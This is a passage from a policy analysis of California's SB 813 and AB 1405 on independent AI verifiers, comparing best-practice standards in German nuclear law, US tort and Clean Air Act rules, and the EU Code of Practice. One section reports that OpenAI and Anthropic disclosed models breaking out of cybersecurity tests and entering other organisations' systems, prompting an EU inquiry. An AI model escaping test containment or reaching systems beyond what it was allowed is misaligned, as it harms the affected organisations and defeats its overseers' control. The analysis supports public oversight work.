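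The remaining amendment rewrote the minimum tier. A minimum compliance standard would now evaluate whether the "operational effectiveness" of an AI system and the "design and implementation of internal controls" for it meet the requirements of state law. Internal controls are the checks a company places on its own work, such as a rule that two senior people must approve a release.

This is auditing language, and it probably came from the accounting profession. The same amendments gave a seat on the commission to an accountant with experience assessing AI, and required the commission to consider standards from professional accountancy bodies.

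### Tiers on different scales

In June, both tiers tested a system for the same four qualities, so the commission could have put them on one scale, with one level of reliability for the minimum and a higher level for the advanced tier. In July, the minimum became mainly a test of controls, while the advanced tier still required outcomes.

"Substantially exceeds" has no obvious meaning when the two tiers measure different things. A railing of a metre and a half clearly exceeds a legal minimum of one metre, because both are heights. But suppose the minimum compliance standard requires two people to approve each release of a model, while the higher tier measures how often the model gives dangerous answers. The number of approvals does not convert into a rate of dangerous answers, so a developer that requires ten approvals exceeds the minimum but may still release a much less safe model than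 a developer that requires only two.

The mismatch was partial. The July 2 draft still referred to minimum "safety, efficacy, reliability, and security requirements", and "operational effectiveness" could mean how well the AI system itself works, which is a kind of result. If so, the minimum would depend on the results state law requires, and SB 53 requires none for frontier models. Auditors, however, use a similar phrase, "operating effectiveness", for whether a control works in practice over a period of time. If the Legislature meant something like that, the minimum tier was entirely about controls.

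The commission could have avoided the problem by requiring a developer to show first that it complied with the law, and then that its system followed emerging best practice and achieved good outcomes. This is probably the most workable reading, but it makes "substantially exceeds" redundant, because a system that passed the tests for practice and outcomes would automatically exceed the law. Courts usually assume that a legislature meant every phrase in a definition to have some effect.

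### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model that is capable enough in biology to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In its framework, the developer promises to train the model to refuse requests for such help and to test the refusals before release. The developer keeps both promises, so it complies with SB 53.

Suppose also that the commission has published an advanced safety standard for models of this kind, with three invented requirements:

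- The developer substantially exceeds the minimum if outside experts test its safeguards before release and every three months afterwards. SB 53 makes outside testing optional.
- The emerging best practice is a separate AI system that screens every conversation and blocks dangerous answers. Three leading developers already use such a screen.
- The required outcome is that outside testers get dangerous help in no more than 1% of their attempts.

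The developer hires the experts and installs a screen. The testers succeed in 8 of 2,000 attempts, a rate of 0.4%. The model passes all three tests.

Now suppose the screen works badly in less common languages. The testers notice this, switch languages and succeed 90 times, a rate of 4.5%. The developer has done what the leading companies do, but the model fails the outcome standard.

In a different version, the developer installs no screen but removes the dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The testers succeed only 4 times, a rate of 0.2%. This is the best result of the three, but the model fails the best-practice standard because it lacks the recognised safeguard and no other developer filters its data this way yet.

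| Version of the model | Outside testing | Best practice | Successful attempts out of 2,000 | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that works well | Yes | Yes | 8 (0.4%) | Yes |
| Screen with a language gap | Yes | Yes | 90 (4.5%) | No, fails on outcome |
| Filtered training data, no screen | Yes | No | 4 (0.2%) | No, fails on practice |

The model with the language gap would have met a standard based only on best practice, and the model with filtered data would have met one based only on outcomes.

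There is a case for failing even the model with the best result, because the testers measured only the attacks they thought of. A user might paste the missing biology into the conversation from scientific papers, and without a screen there would be less to stop the model from using it. Requiring best practice as well gives some protection when there is little evidence about outcomes.

The drawback is that a developer who finds a better method before anyone else does not qualify. Unlike the European code of practice, SB 813's definition made no exception for alternatives that work at least as well. The commission might have counted data filtering as an emerging best practice based on one developer's results. But if every measure that works counts as best practice, the best-practice test adds almost nothing to the outcome test.

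The 1% limit matters as much as the choice of tests. The model with the language gap would have met the standard if the limit were 5%, and none of the three would have met it at 0.3%. Even a 0.4% success rate may be too high for a risk this severe. If every attempt were independent and the developer never blocked the account, someone who tried 500 times would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An IVO could therefore have found that the first model achieved a demonstrable outcome that promotes safety, but doubted that its level of risk was appropriate.

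### A California meaning of "substantially exceeds"

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill partly because of this definition. In its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it argued that a state-specific definition of substantially exceeding compliance "adds to a growing patchwork rather than reducing it". It pointed to a proposal for IVOs in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut (SB 5), each with its own process and assumptions. Developers working in several states might then face technically incompatible sets of "best practices", without a clear gain in safety.

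TechNet also warned in the letter that California was negotiating separate audit requirements in two other bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. TechNet described these as covering frontier models, but the committee described them in its analysis as companion chatbot bills. According to the August analysis that CalMatters reproduces, the California Department of Technology feared that SB 813 and SB 53 would produce inconsistent or competing standards because both covered frontier models.

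The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported the bill, answered that the advanced tier would give developers who exceed the legal minimum "a credible way to show it". Fathom, another supporter, argued that the standard could become a de facto national one, much as states recognise each other's professional licences.

TechNet's objection is weaker against a voluntary standard than against a binding one, because developers could ignore California's advanced tier. The July amendments also partly addressed the objection. They required the commission to align its standards with existing frameworks where practicable, and to accept audits that a developer had already commissioned for similar purposes if they met the bill's requirements.

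However, aligning the best practices would not have made "substantially exceeds" consistent across states, because the definition measured a system against California law. A developer that hired an outside auditor for a yearly compliance audit would go beyond California's minimum, but from 2028 the same audit will only meet the minimum in Illinois. The same model with the same safeguards could therefore count as advanced in one state but not in another.

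This also limits the supporters' reply. An IVO's assessment would be more credible than a developer's own claims, as long as the IVO was competent and independent. But to learn much from the result, a customer in another state would still need to know what California law required and how far beyond it the commission considered "substantial". Results from the outcome test could have been easier to interpret outside California. A finding that outside experts got dangerous help in 8 of 2,000 attempts means the same thing in Ohio as in California, provided the report explains who the experts were and what they tried.

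## What did California enact in the end?

The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, sets out how a state agency is to recognise organisations qualified to assess AI systems, and lets those organisations propose their own tests. It contains no safety standard for the systems. On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

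Drafts reproduced by CalMatters show that SB 813 had already changed several times. When McNerney introduced it in February 2025, it was about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. A month later he replaced the whole text with a plan for certifying AI models.

### 2025: certificates that helped in court

Under the March 2025 draft, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs) for three years at a time. An MRO would have certified that developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained protection from lawsuits.

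The March draft made this protection an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure him. If an MRO had certified the model by the time of the injury, the developer could, on a literal reading, have used the certificate to win the case even if the user proved that the developer had been careless. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The draft did not limit the defence to developers, so a company that had built the chatbot on someone else's certified model could have used it too.

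On May 1, 2025, a weaker protection replaced the defence. If the model was certified at the time of the injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff could have overcome this presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to it. In the chatbot case, internal emails showing that the developer had ignored failed safety tests would probably have been enough. The presumption covered only developers, and it would have given them little protection against a product liability claim that did not depend on carelessness.

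How much either version protected the public depended on how demanding the MROs were. The Attorney General had to decide whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but could not modify the plan. If a certified model caused significant harm, the Attorney General could revoke the MRO's designation. That would not have helped people the model had already injured, because the developer's legal protection depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury.

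The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 in April 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back the following month. The Appropriations Committee's analysis warned that the presumption might encourage lawsuits and make them more complex, which is surprising because the presumption favoured defendants.

### January 2026: a commission to choose the verifiers

McNerney revived the bill on January 5, 2026, without any protection from lawsuits. The new version renamed the multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) independent verification organizations (IVOs) and moved the power to designate them from the Attorney General to a new state commission. It barred the commission's eight members from working for AI companies or directly owning shares in them. IVOs would still have certified models and ensured heightened care.

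This draft let IVOs set the safety level, but each applicant had to propose a definition of acceptable risk, metrics for measuring it, a target for each metric and the data supporting the targets. The commission could reject a plan it found inadequate but, like the Attorney General before it, could not rewrite one.

The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7 on January 27.

### August 2026: the tiers disappear

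The June rewrite made the commission responsible for writing both tiers of standards, minimum compliance and advanced safety. In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that this version's ongoing costs would likely total tens of millions of dollars, for outside experts, new staff and formal rulemaking. It also noted that the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which would house the commission, had existed only since July 1.

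The committee nevertheless approved the bill 11 to 3 on August 13, with the tiers intact. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists one change to the text, the removal of "contingency language". The July draft would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

McNerney's amendments of August 24 then deleted the commission, both tiers and the list of what the standards had to cover. They also moved the work to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's Department of Technology.

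None of the published legislative analyses from August explains why the tiers were deleted. The floor analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describe the amended bill without mentioning the earlier tiers. The Senate's analysis of August 30 notes only that the Assembly's amendments "recast the responsibilities" of the agency and the IVOs, added reporting requirements and made conforming changes. Earlier analyses record objections to the cost, to the overlap with SB 53 and to separate Californian standards, but no analysis links these to the deletion.

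After final amendments on August 26, the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 30. The Senate agreed to the changes 37 to 0 the same day, according to the official history.

| Version | Who designates the verifiers | Who sets the level of safety | Effect on an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Each MRO | Certification is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
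| May 2025 | Attorney General | Each MRO | Court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | State commission | Each IVO, with written targets | None |
| July 2026 | State agency, using the commission's criteria | The commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted | Government Operations Agency | No one is required to | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

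### What the law requires

The law, Chapter 179 of California's statutes for 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to do most of the work the law assigns it. By then it must publish the requirements for applying to become an IVO and the criteria for judging applicants. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

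An applicant must submit its qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least four things about it:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
- whether it manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

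The enacted law drops the July draft's criterion about verifying an appropriate level of risk. An IVO must be able to assess how risky a model is, but does not have to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

The rules on independence changed in the last week. The August 24 text defined an IVO as an auditor without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A strict reading might have excluded an auditor that earned most of its income from one developer. The enacted text drops "financial" and allows IVOs to accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. That condition removes the most obvious way to buy a favourable assessment, but an IVO could still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again, although the agency must consider whether financial relationships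 affect an applicant's judgment.

The agency can suspend or remove an IVO under procedures it develops. These must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity and "failures to adhere to appropriate standards". The law does not specify which standards are appropriate.

The agency must convene working groups to advise it on identifying standards and developing its criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency then reports their findings to the Legislature, but the law sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to adopt the standards the groups identify.

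Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods, any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and any changes to the information in its application. It need not include the IVO's findings. The January draft would have required IVOs to report the combined results of their assessments, the fixes they had prescribed and whether developers had made them.

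The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California.

### An audit as evidence

The law may affect developers mainly through lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant to the case but does not decide it. McNerney agreed to an early version of this clause in July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill.

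Unlike the certificates in the 2025 drafts, an audit is only one fact among many. In the case of the cleaning products, it could even help the user, for example if the auditor had warned about dangerous household advice and the developer had ignored the warning.

The enacted clause is likely to cause disputes because it refers to standards "identified" under the law but doesn't define when a standard counts as identified. The July draft referred to standards that the state had "published", which would have been easy to look up. Under the enacted wording, if a working group lists a dozen testing frameworks in its report, a developer could argue that the group has identified all twelve, while a plaintiff could reply that only the agency can identify a standard.

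It is also unclear whether an IVO's assessment counts as an "audit". The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, whereas IVOs specialize in assessing the risks of the model itself. A court might read "audit" broadly enough to include both, but a developer can't be sure it would.

The definition of an IVO has a related problem. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who conducts covered audits for others, but under another clause an IVO can register without conducting compliance audits. A research group that only tests models for dangerous capabilities seems to fail the definition, even though that clause was probably written for groups like it. The agency may have to resolve this in its criteria.

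### AB 1405 and the auditor registry

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, deals with compliance auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it requires the Government Operations Agency to set up an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029, and allows only registered auditors to conduct covered AI audits from that date. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

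The two laws define a covered audit the same way but cover different work. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two senior staff will approve every release. A registered auditor could check whether they did, while an IVO could test whether the model they approved helps people make weapons. From 2029, an organisation that wants to do both will probably need to be registered as well as designated.

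SB 53 does not require a compliance audit, so AB 1405 will at first govern who may perform audits that are voluntary for frontier developers. The laws could still affect later legislation. In July the Assembly committee noted that several California bills, including an early draft of SB 53, had lost their audit requirements before passing. As a possible explanation, it quoted a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to be certified, follow professional standards and face consequences for misconduct. If the registry and the IVO criteria meet these demands, one of the stronger arguments against mandatory audits will no longer apply.

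### The verifiers now choose the test

The two-tier drafts left many questions about the higher standard open, but they made a state commission responsible for answering them. The enacted law lets the IVOs decide what counts as exceeding the minimum, but does not require them to do so.

Suppose two organisations apply for designation. One has experts spend 300 hours trying to get dangerous biological help from a model, and approves the model if they succeed in no more than 1% of attempts. The other uses public test questions and accepts a failure rate of 5%. If both have competent staff and sound finances, the agency could designate both. A developer could then hire the second and truthfully announce that a state-designated IVO had approved its model.

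The enacted law requires only metrics and methods, not the targets that the January 2026 draft required. An IVO could measure how often a model gives dangerous answers, report the number and leave customers to decide whether it is low enough. That might be more honest where nobody knows the right limit, but developers would have no recognised way to show that they had exceeded the legal minimum.

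The agency still has some influence. It could decide that an applicant relying on public test questions lacks the expertise to assess risk, since developers may have trained their models on those questions. It could also treat a standard identified by the working groups as one of the "appropriate" standards that IVOs must follow. Over time, these decisions could produce something close to a common test. But the law does not require the agency to do either, and the criteria it must write are for judging verifiers, not AI systems. The law now mentions "emerging best practices" only as one of the developments the agency must consider when it updates its criteria for IVOs.

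The standards in the two laws are for the people who assess AI, and SB 813 does not require any developer to have an assessment. The official descriptions are easy to misread on this point. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, whose headline implies such a requirement, the governor's office described the laws as the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. In the final Senate analysis, McNerney still calls for "strong yet workable standards" written by independent experts, repeating his words from July, when the bill had a commission to produce them.

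### Who supported the final bills

Fathom, which had sponsored SB 813, still supported it at the end. The final Assembly analyses quote Fathom's letter about an earlier version. Two of the letter's four arguments fit the enacted law well: IVOs can update their methods as the technology changes, and technical experts rather than legislators choose the tests. Fathom's description of the model as "outcome-based" fits less well, because the law no longer requires anyone to set an outcome.

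The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that a Californian system for IVOs was premature while national and international standards were still developing, and that SB 813 did not do enough to ensure that IVOs would be competent. It also objected that the bill left "identified standards" undefined, which it thought could make voluntary audits a de facto expectation in lawsuits. This last objection is strong, given the clause's wording. The complaint about competence is harder to judge until the agency publishes its criteria. The argument that the system is premature is somewhat at odds with other trade groups' earlier complaint that AI auditors had no professional framework, since someone must build that framework before the field can mature.

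Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. Anthropic supported SB 813 as a "simple but important step". In the letter quoted in the Senate's final analysis, it distinguished auditors, who check a company's internal controls, from IVOs, which can assess an advanced model's capabilities and whether it could cause a catastrophe. It added that more work was needed to require developers to put safeguards in place and have independent experts evaluate them.

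In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for qualified third parties to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. Under Anthropic's accompanying policy framework, the independent evaluator would also publicly review the developer's risk report and disclose whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment. SB 813 does not require an IVO to publish its conclusions.

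## Can best practice serve as a legal standard?

The drafts of SB 813 never explained how a commission would decide which practices are best. Other laws and courts have based legal duties on industry practice for decades, in fields such as nuclear power, shipping and air pollution, and the European Union now does so for frontier AI. Their experience suggests that best practice can serve as a legal standard. How strict the standard is depends on whose practice counts, how many companies there are to compare, and who makes the final decision.

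### Three rungs in German law

In 1972, German authorities granted a first construction permit at Kalkar for a fast breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes new fuel as it runs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, and a lower court doubted that parliament could leave so much undefined. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law and compared three ways for a statute to keep up with technology.

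- **Generally recognised technical rules.** An agency or court only has to find out what most practising technicians think, and a company has to do what they accept. The court's complaint about this wording was that it lags behind the technology.
- **State of the art.** A measure can count before the profession has generally recognised it or confirmed it in practice. A company therefore has to follow new developments and can't simply wait for its peers. Officials have a harder job, because a survey of opinion no longer settles the matter.
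- **State of science and technology.** This is the wording of the Atomic Energy Act. A company must take the precautions that current science shows to be necessary, whether or not anyone in the industry uses them. If a necessary precaution is not yet technically possible, the authorities must refuse the licence.

Suppose most AI developers train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and two of them also use a second AI system to screen every conversation. A university team then shows that a patient attacker can get past both safeguards, and nobody knows how to stop this. Refusal training would probably satisfy the first wording, while the second would also require the screen. The third might require a developer to hold the model back until someone found a defence.

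Even the strictest wording does not require zero risk. The court accepted that the authorities could license a reactor without being certain that no accident would happen, but the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it had to be. Parliament had let the licensing authorities decide how much of this residual risk to accept. The judges thought this was constitutional because the authorities could adjust safety measures faster than parliament could, and they wrote that fixing rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety".

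### When a whole industry is careless

American courts reached a related result without a statute that mentioned best practice. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but the tugs missed it because their radios, which belonged to the crew, were not working. Four other tows heading the same way had taken shelter, and the masters who testified had relied partly on an earlier forecast.

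In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radios, even though only one coastal shipping line supplied them. A radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and the only way to learn of some dangers at sea. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

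The decision in *The T.J. Hooper* is slightly narrower than its reputation. Hand found that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so the court only had to side with the more careful companies. Washington State's Supreme Court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court held two of them negligent for omitting a cheap, harmless test. American courts usually treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof.

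Hand later put the reasoning into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). For example, if a safeguard costs $5 million a year and the possible loss is $1 billion, a developer should adopt it if it cuts the yearly probability of that loss by more than half a percentage point. For catastrophic AI risk, nobody can estimate P well enough to make this calculation with confidence. The practices of careful competitors are then some of the best evidence a court has, although they are not themselves the legal test.

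### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term currently means models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

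The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments. The Code distinguishes best practice from the "state of the art". A best practice is what providers themselves accept as the best way to assess or reduce systemic risk at the time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and goes beyond best practice. The Code also recognises innovations that go beyond the state of the art.

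Like the German court, the drafters distinguished what a field accepts from what its most advanced work makes possible. Developers must usually take "appropriate" measures, which can come from any of the three levels. Under a recital, however, appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For instance, a developer could use a simple test to show that a model knows too little chemistry to help with a weapon, but it would need better methods if the result were close.

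The Code uses its strictest wording mainly for how developers study risk. Their frameworks, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must be at least state of the art. Safety measures only have to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people trying to defeat them. This makes sense while nobody knows which safeguards work best, because good measurements should reveal a bad safeguard. It also means a developer with excellent tests and ordinary safeguards may comply, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable.

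### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

Under the Code, the developer makes the first decision. For each main systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be above the level its model has reached. The developer must also explain how these tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a developer's second tier for biological risk begins at a score of 40 out of 100 on a test of laboratory skills, and its new model scores 38. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for errors in testing, later improvements to the model, and users getting around safeguards. If skilled testers could plausibly have raised the score to 40, the developer should apply the second tier's safeguards now.

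Under the Code, a developer must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. SB 53 contains no such duty to stop. The Code also requires a yearly assessment of whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it, so a framework designed for the wrong attackers should not pass indefinitely.

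However, the Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, and two developers could choose different tiers for the same danger. In the Kalkar case, a public authority decided how much residual risk to accept before the plant could operate. The EU has no equivalent licence for AI models. The AI Office receives the developer's unredacted framework and a report on each model and can dispute the reasoning, but the developer can release the model without the Office's approval.

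### Who signed, and what they gain

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign, saying that participation could harm AI innovation in Europe.

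Signing the Code mainly makes compliance easier to show. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that has not signed must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

The Commission suggests that such a company could do this through a "gap analysis" comparing its measures with the Code's. The Code will therefore probably influence how the AI Office judges Meta too.

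According to the Code's opening section, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so signing is not a safe harbour. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but its duties under the Act would remain. The Commission will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories will have to decide whether to sign the updated version. Between reviews, phrases such as "state of the art" can raise the standard without any change to the text.

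### The missing harmonised standards

The AI Act treats the Code as a stopgap until European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests. Following a harmonised standard gives a company stronger protection than following the Code, because it creates a presumption of conformity. Regulators must then assume that the company complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

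A harmonised standard could also be more precise. The Code requires evaluations to be state of the art, while a standard might specify how many hours testers spend attacking a model, what tools they have and how they report the results. Developers could then tell more easily when they had done enough. But a specific test can become outdated while it still gives legal protection, which is the disadvantage the German court saw in rigid rules.

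These standards are late even where the EU began work early. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies did not yet have the standards. A harmonised standard for frontier developers is probably further away, since the 2023 request did not cover the safety of general-purpose models. In the meantime, the Code lets signatories rely on international standards to the extent that they cover the same subjects.

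### The first test of the Commission's powers

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The first major case concerns the July hack of Hugging Face and similar incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken out of cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information.

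By December 6 the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies could face fines of up to 3% of annual sales. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

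*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, but the Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Signing the voluntary Code can't extend the Act's scope, so if the models were unreleased, the companies may have promised to control a risk that the Commission can't punish them for neglecting under the Act.

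The Code's reporting rules fit the incidents better than California's do. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if no one has died and the damage is below a billion dollars.

If the Commission does have jurisdiction, it will still need to work out what the state of the art was in mid-2026 for containing a model during tests of its hacking ability. The German court identified this task as a drawback of the phrase "state of the art". The Commission may find that few people outside a handful of developers know enough to answer, and it is investigating two of those developers.

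### The best five out of five

Legislators could try to avoid such disputes with a formula. The US Clean Air Act does this for factories and other sources of hazardous air pollutants. For existing sources, the minimum standard is the average emission limit achieved by the best-performing 12% of sources in a category. If the category has fewer than 30 sources, regulators use the best five.

| Sources in the category | Sources that set the minimum | Share of the category |
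|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 29 | 5 | 17% |
| 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |

In a category of 100 factories, 88 are outside the leading group, and most of those will have to improve. Only about five developers are at the very front of AI, so their "best five" would be the whole group. Even with 15 providers, the upper end of what the Code's chairs expected, a third of them would set the standard.

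Suppose outside testers try to get dangerous biological help from five developers' models, and succeed in 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 12.5% of attempts. The average is 4%, so under a best-five rule four of the developers already comply and only the worst has to change anything. Other formulas based on the same results would give very different limits.

| Rule | Maximum success rate | Developers that must improve |
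|---|---|---|
| Average of the best five | 4% | 1 |
| Middle developer | 2% | 2 |
| Average of the best two | 0.75% | 4 |
| Best developer | 0.5% | 4 |

The best-five rule also loosens the standard for every developer if the worst one becomes careless. If that developer's rate rose from 12.5% to 27.5%, the average would rise to 7%, and the law would allow the others to become less safe too. This can't happen in a category of 200 factories, because the average doesn't include the worst performers.

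A rule based on the best developer avoids that problem. The Clean Air Act offers a precedent, requiring new sources to at least match the best-controlled similar source. This may be the closer analogy for frontier AI, where developers replace their models every few months. But it makes one company's result binding on its rivals. That company may have reached 0.5% with a model that refuses most questions about biology, or with one too weak to give much dangerous help. A regulator would have to decide which models were "similar" before applying the rule.

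A developer whose result becomes the legal limit also has different incentives from one factory among 24, which has little influence on an average. The developer can burden its competitors by improving, or avoid a stricter rule by not disclosing what it could achieve. Regulators can also measure chimney emissions in the same units everywhere, but AI developers use different tests, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

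Regulators could still use leaders' practice as a starting point. The Clean Air Act's formula sets only a minimum, and regulators must go beyond it where they find that further reductions are achievable, taking cost into account. In an industry of five companies, they would have to rely mainly on their own judgement of what is achievable.

### Do developers share a best practice?

Any standard based on practice also requires developers to have enough practices in common. Developers and lawmakers agree on an outline. CSIS found that all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary frameworks it compared call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. The nine documents differ on whether outside experts must evaluate models, and only Anthropic's proposal for legislators lacks security measures.

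There is less agreement on what the frameworks should contain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers' published policies with the Code's measures on release decisions and responsibility for risk. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The comparison is part of the institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies in six areas. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or lower.

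A more detailed study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, which shows how scattered those practices are.

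The gap between 35% and 52% matters for how a legislature words its standard. A duty to match the best company would leave out good practices that only its rivals have adopted. Requiring the best practice on each point would include them, but it would demand more than any company now does. Even the combined framework would meet only about half of the criteria. The percentages depend on the criteria the researchers chose, and they measure what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. But if they are roughly right, best practice in AI is far below what older industries expect.

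### Leaders writing their own rules

A standard based on industry practice gives companies a reason to keep that practice undemanding. The Code's definition of best practice raises this concern because a practice qualifies only if providers accept it. Developers might agree that their current tests are the best available and describe anything more expensive as experimental. Four leading developers have already weakened or abandoned their promises to pause at certain red lines. A law that required companies to match common practice on pausing would have weakened too.

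Leaders could also favour practices that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, such as months of outside testing. To limit this, the Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies.

One reply is that companies do not have the final say over what counts as best practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The state of the art also includes research from outside the companies. In American courts, under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can't excuse carelessness by showing that the rest of its industry is just as careless.

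This reply works only if somebody outside the industry knows enough to disagree with the industry. The judges in *The T.J. Hooper* could understand what a radio did and had testimony from captains who had taken shelter. A court or regulator examining a frontier model may depend on evidence that the developer controls. The Code helps by requiring developers to keep records of why they chose a practice and to give outside evaluators access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Those provisions are probably as important to a standard based on practice as the definition of best practice. American law also limits how far a legislature can let private companies write binding standards.

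### Common but untested

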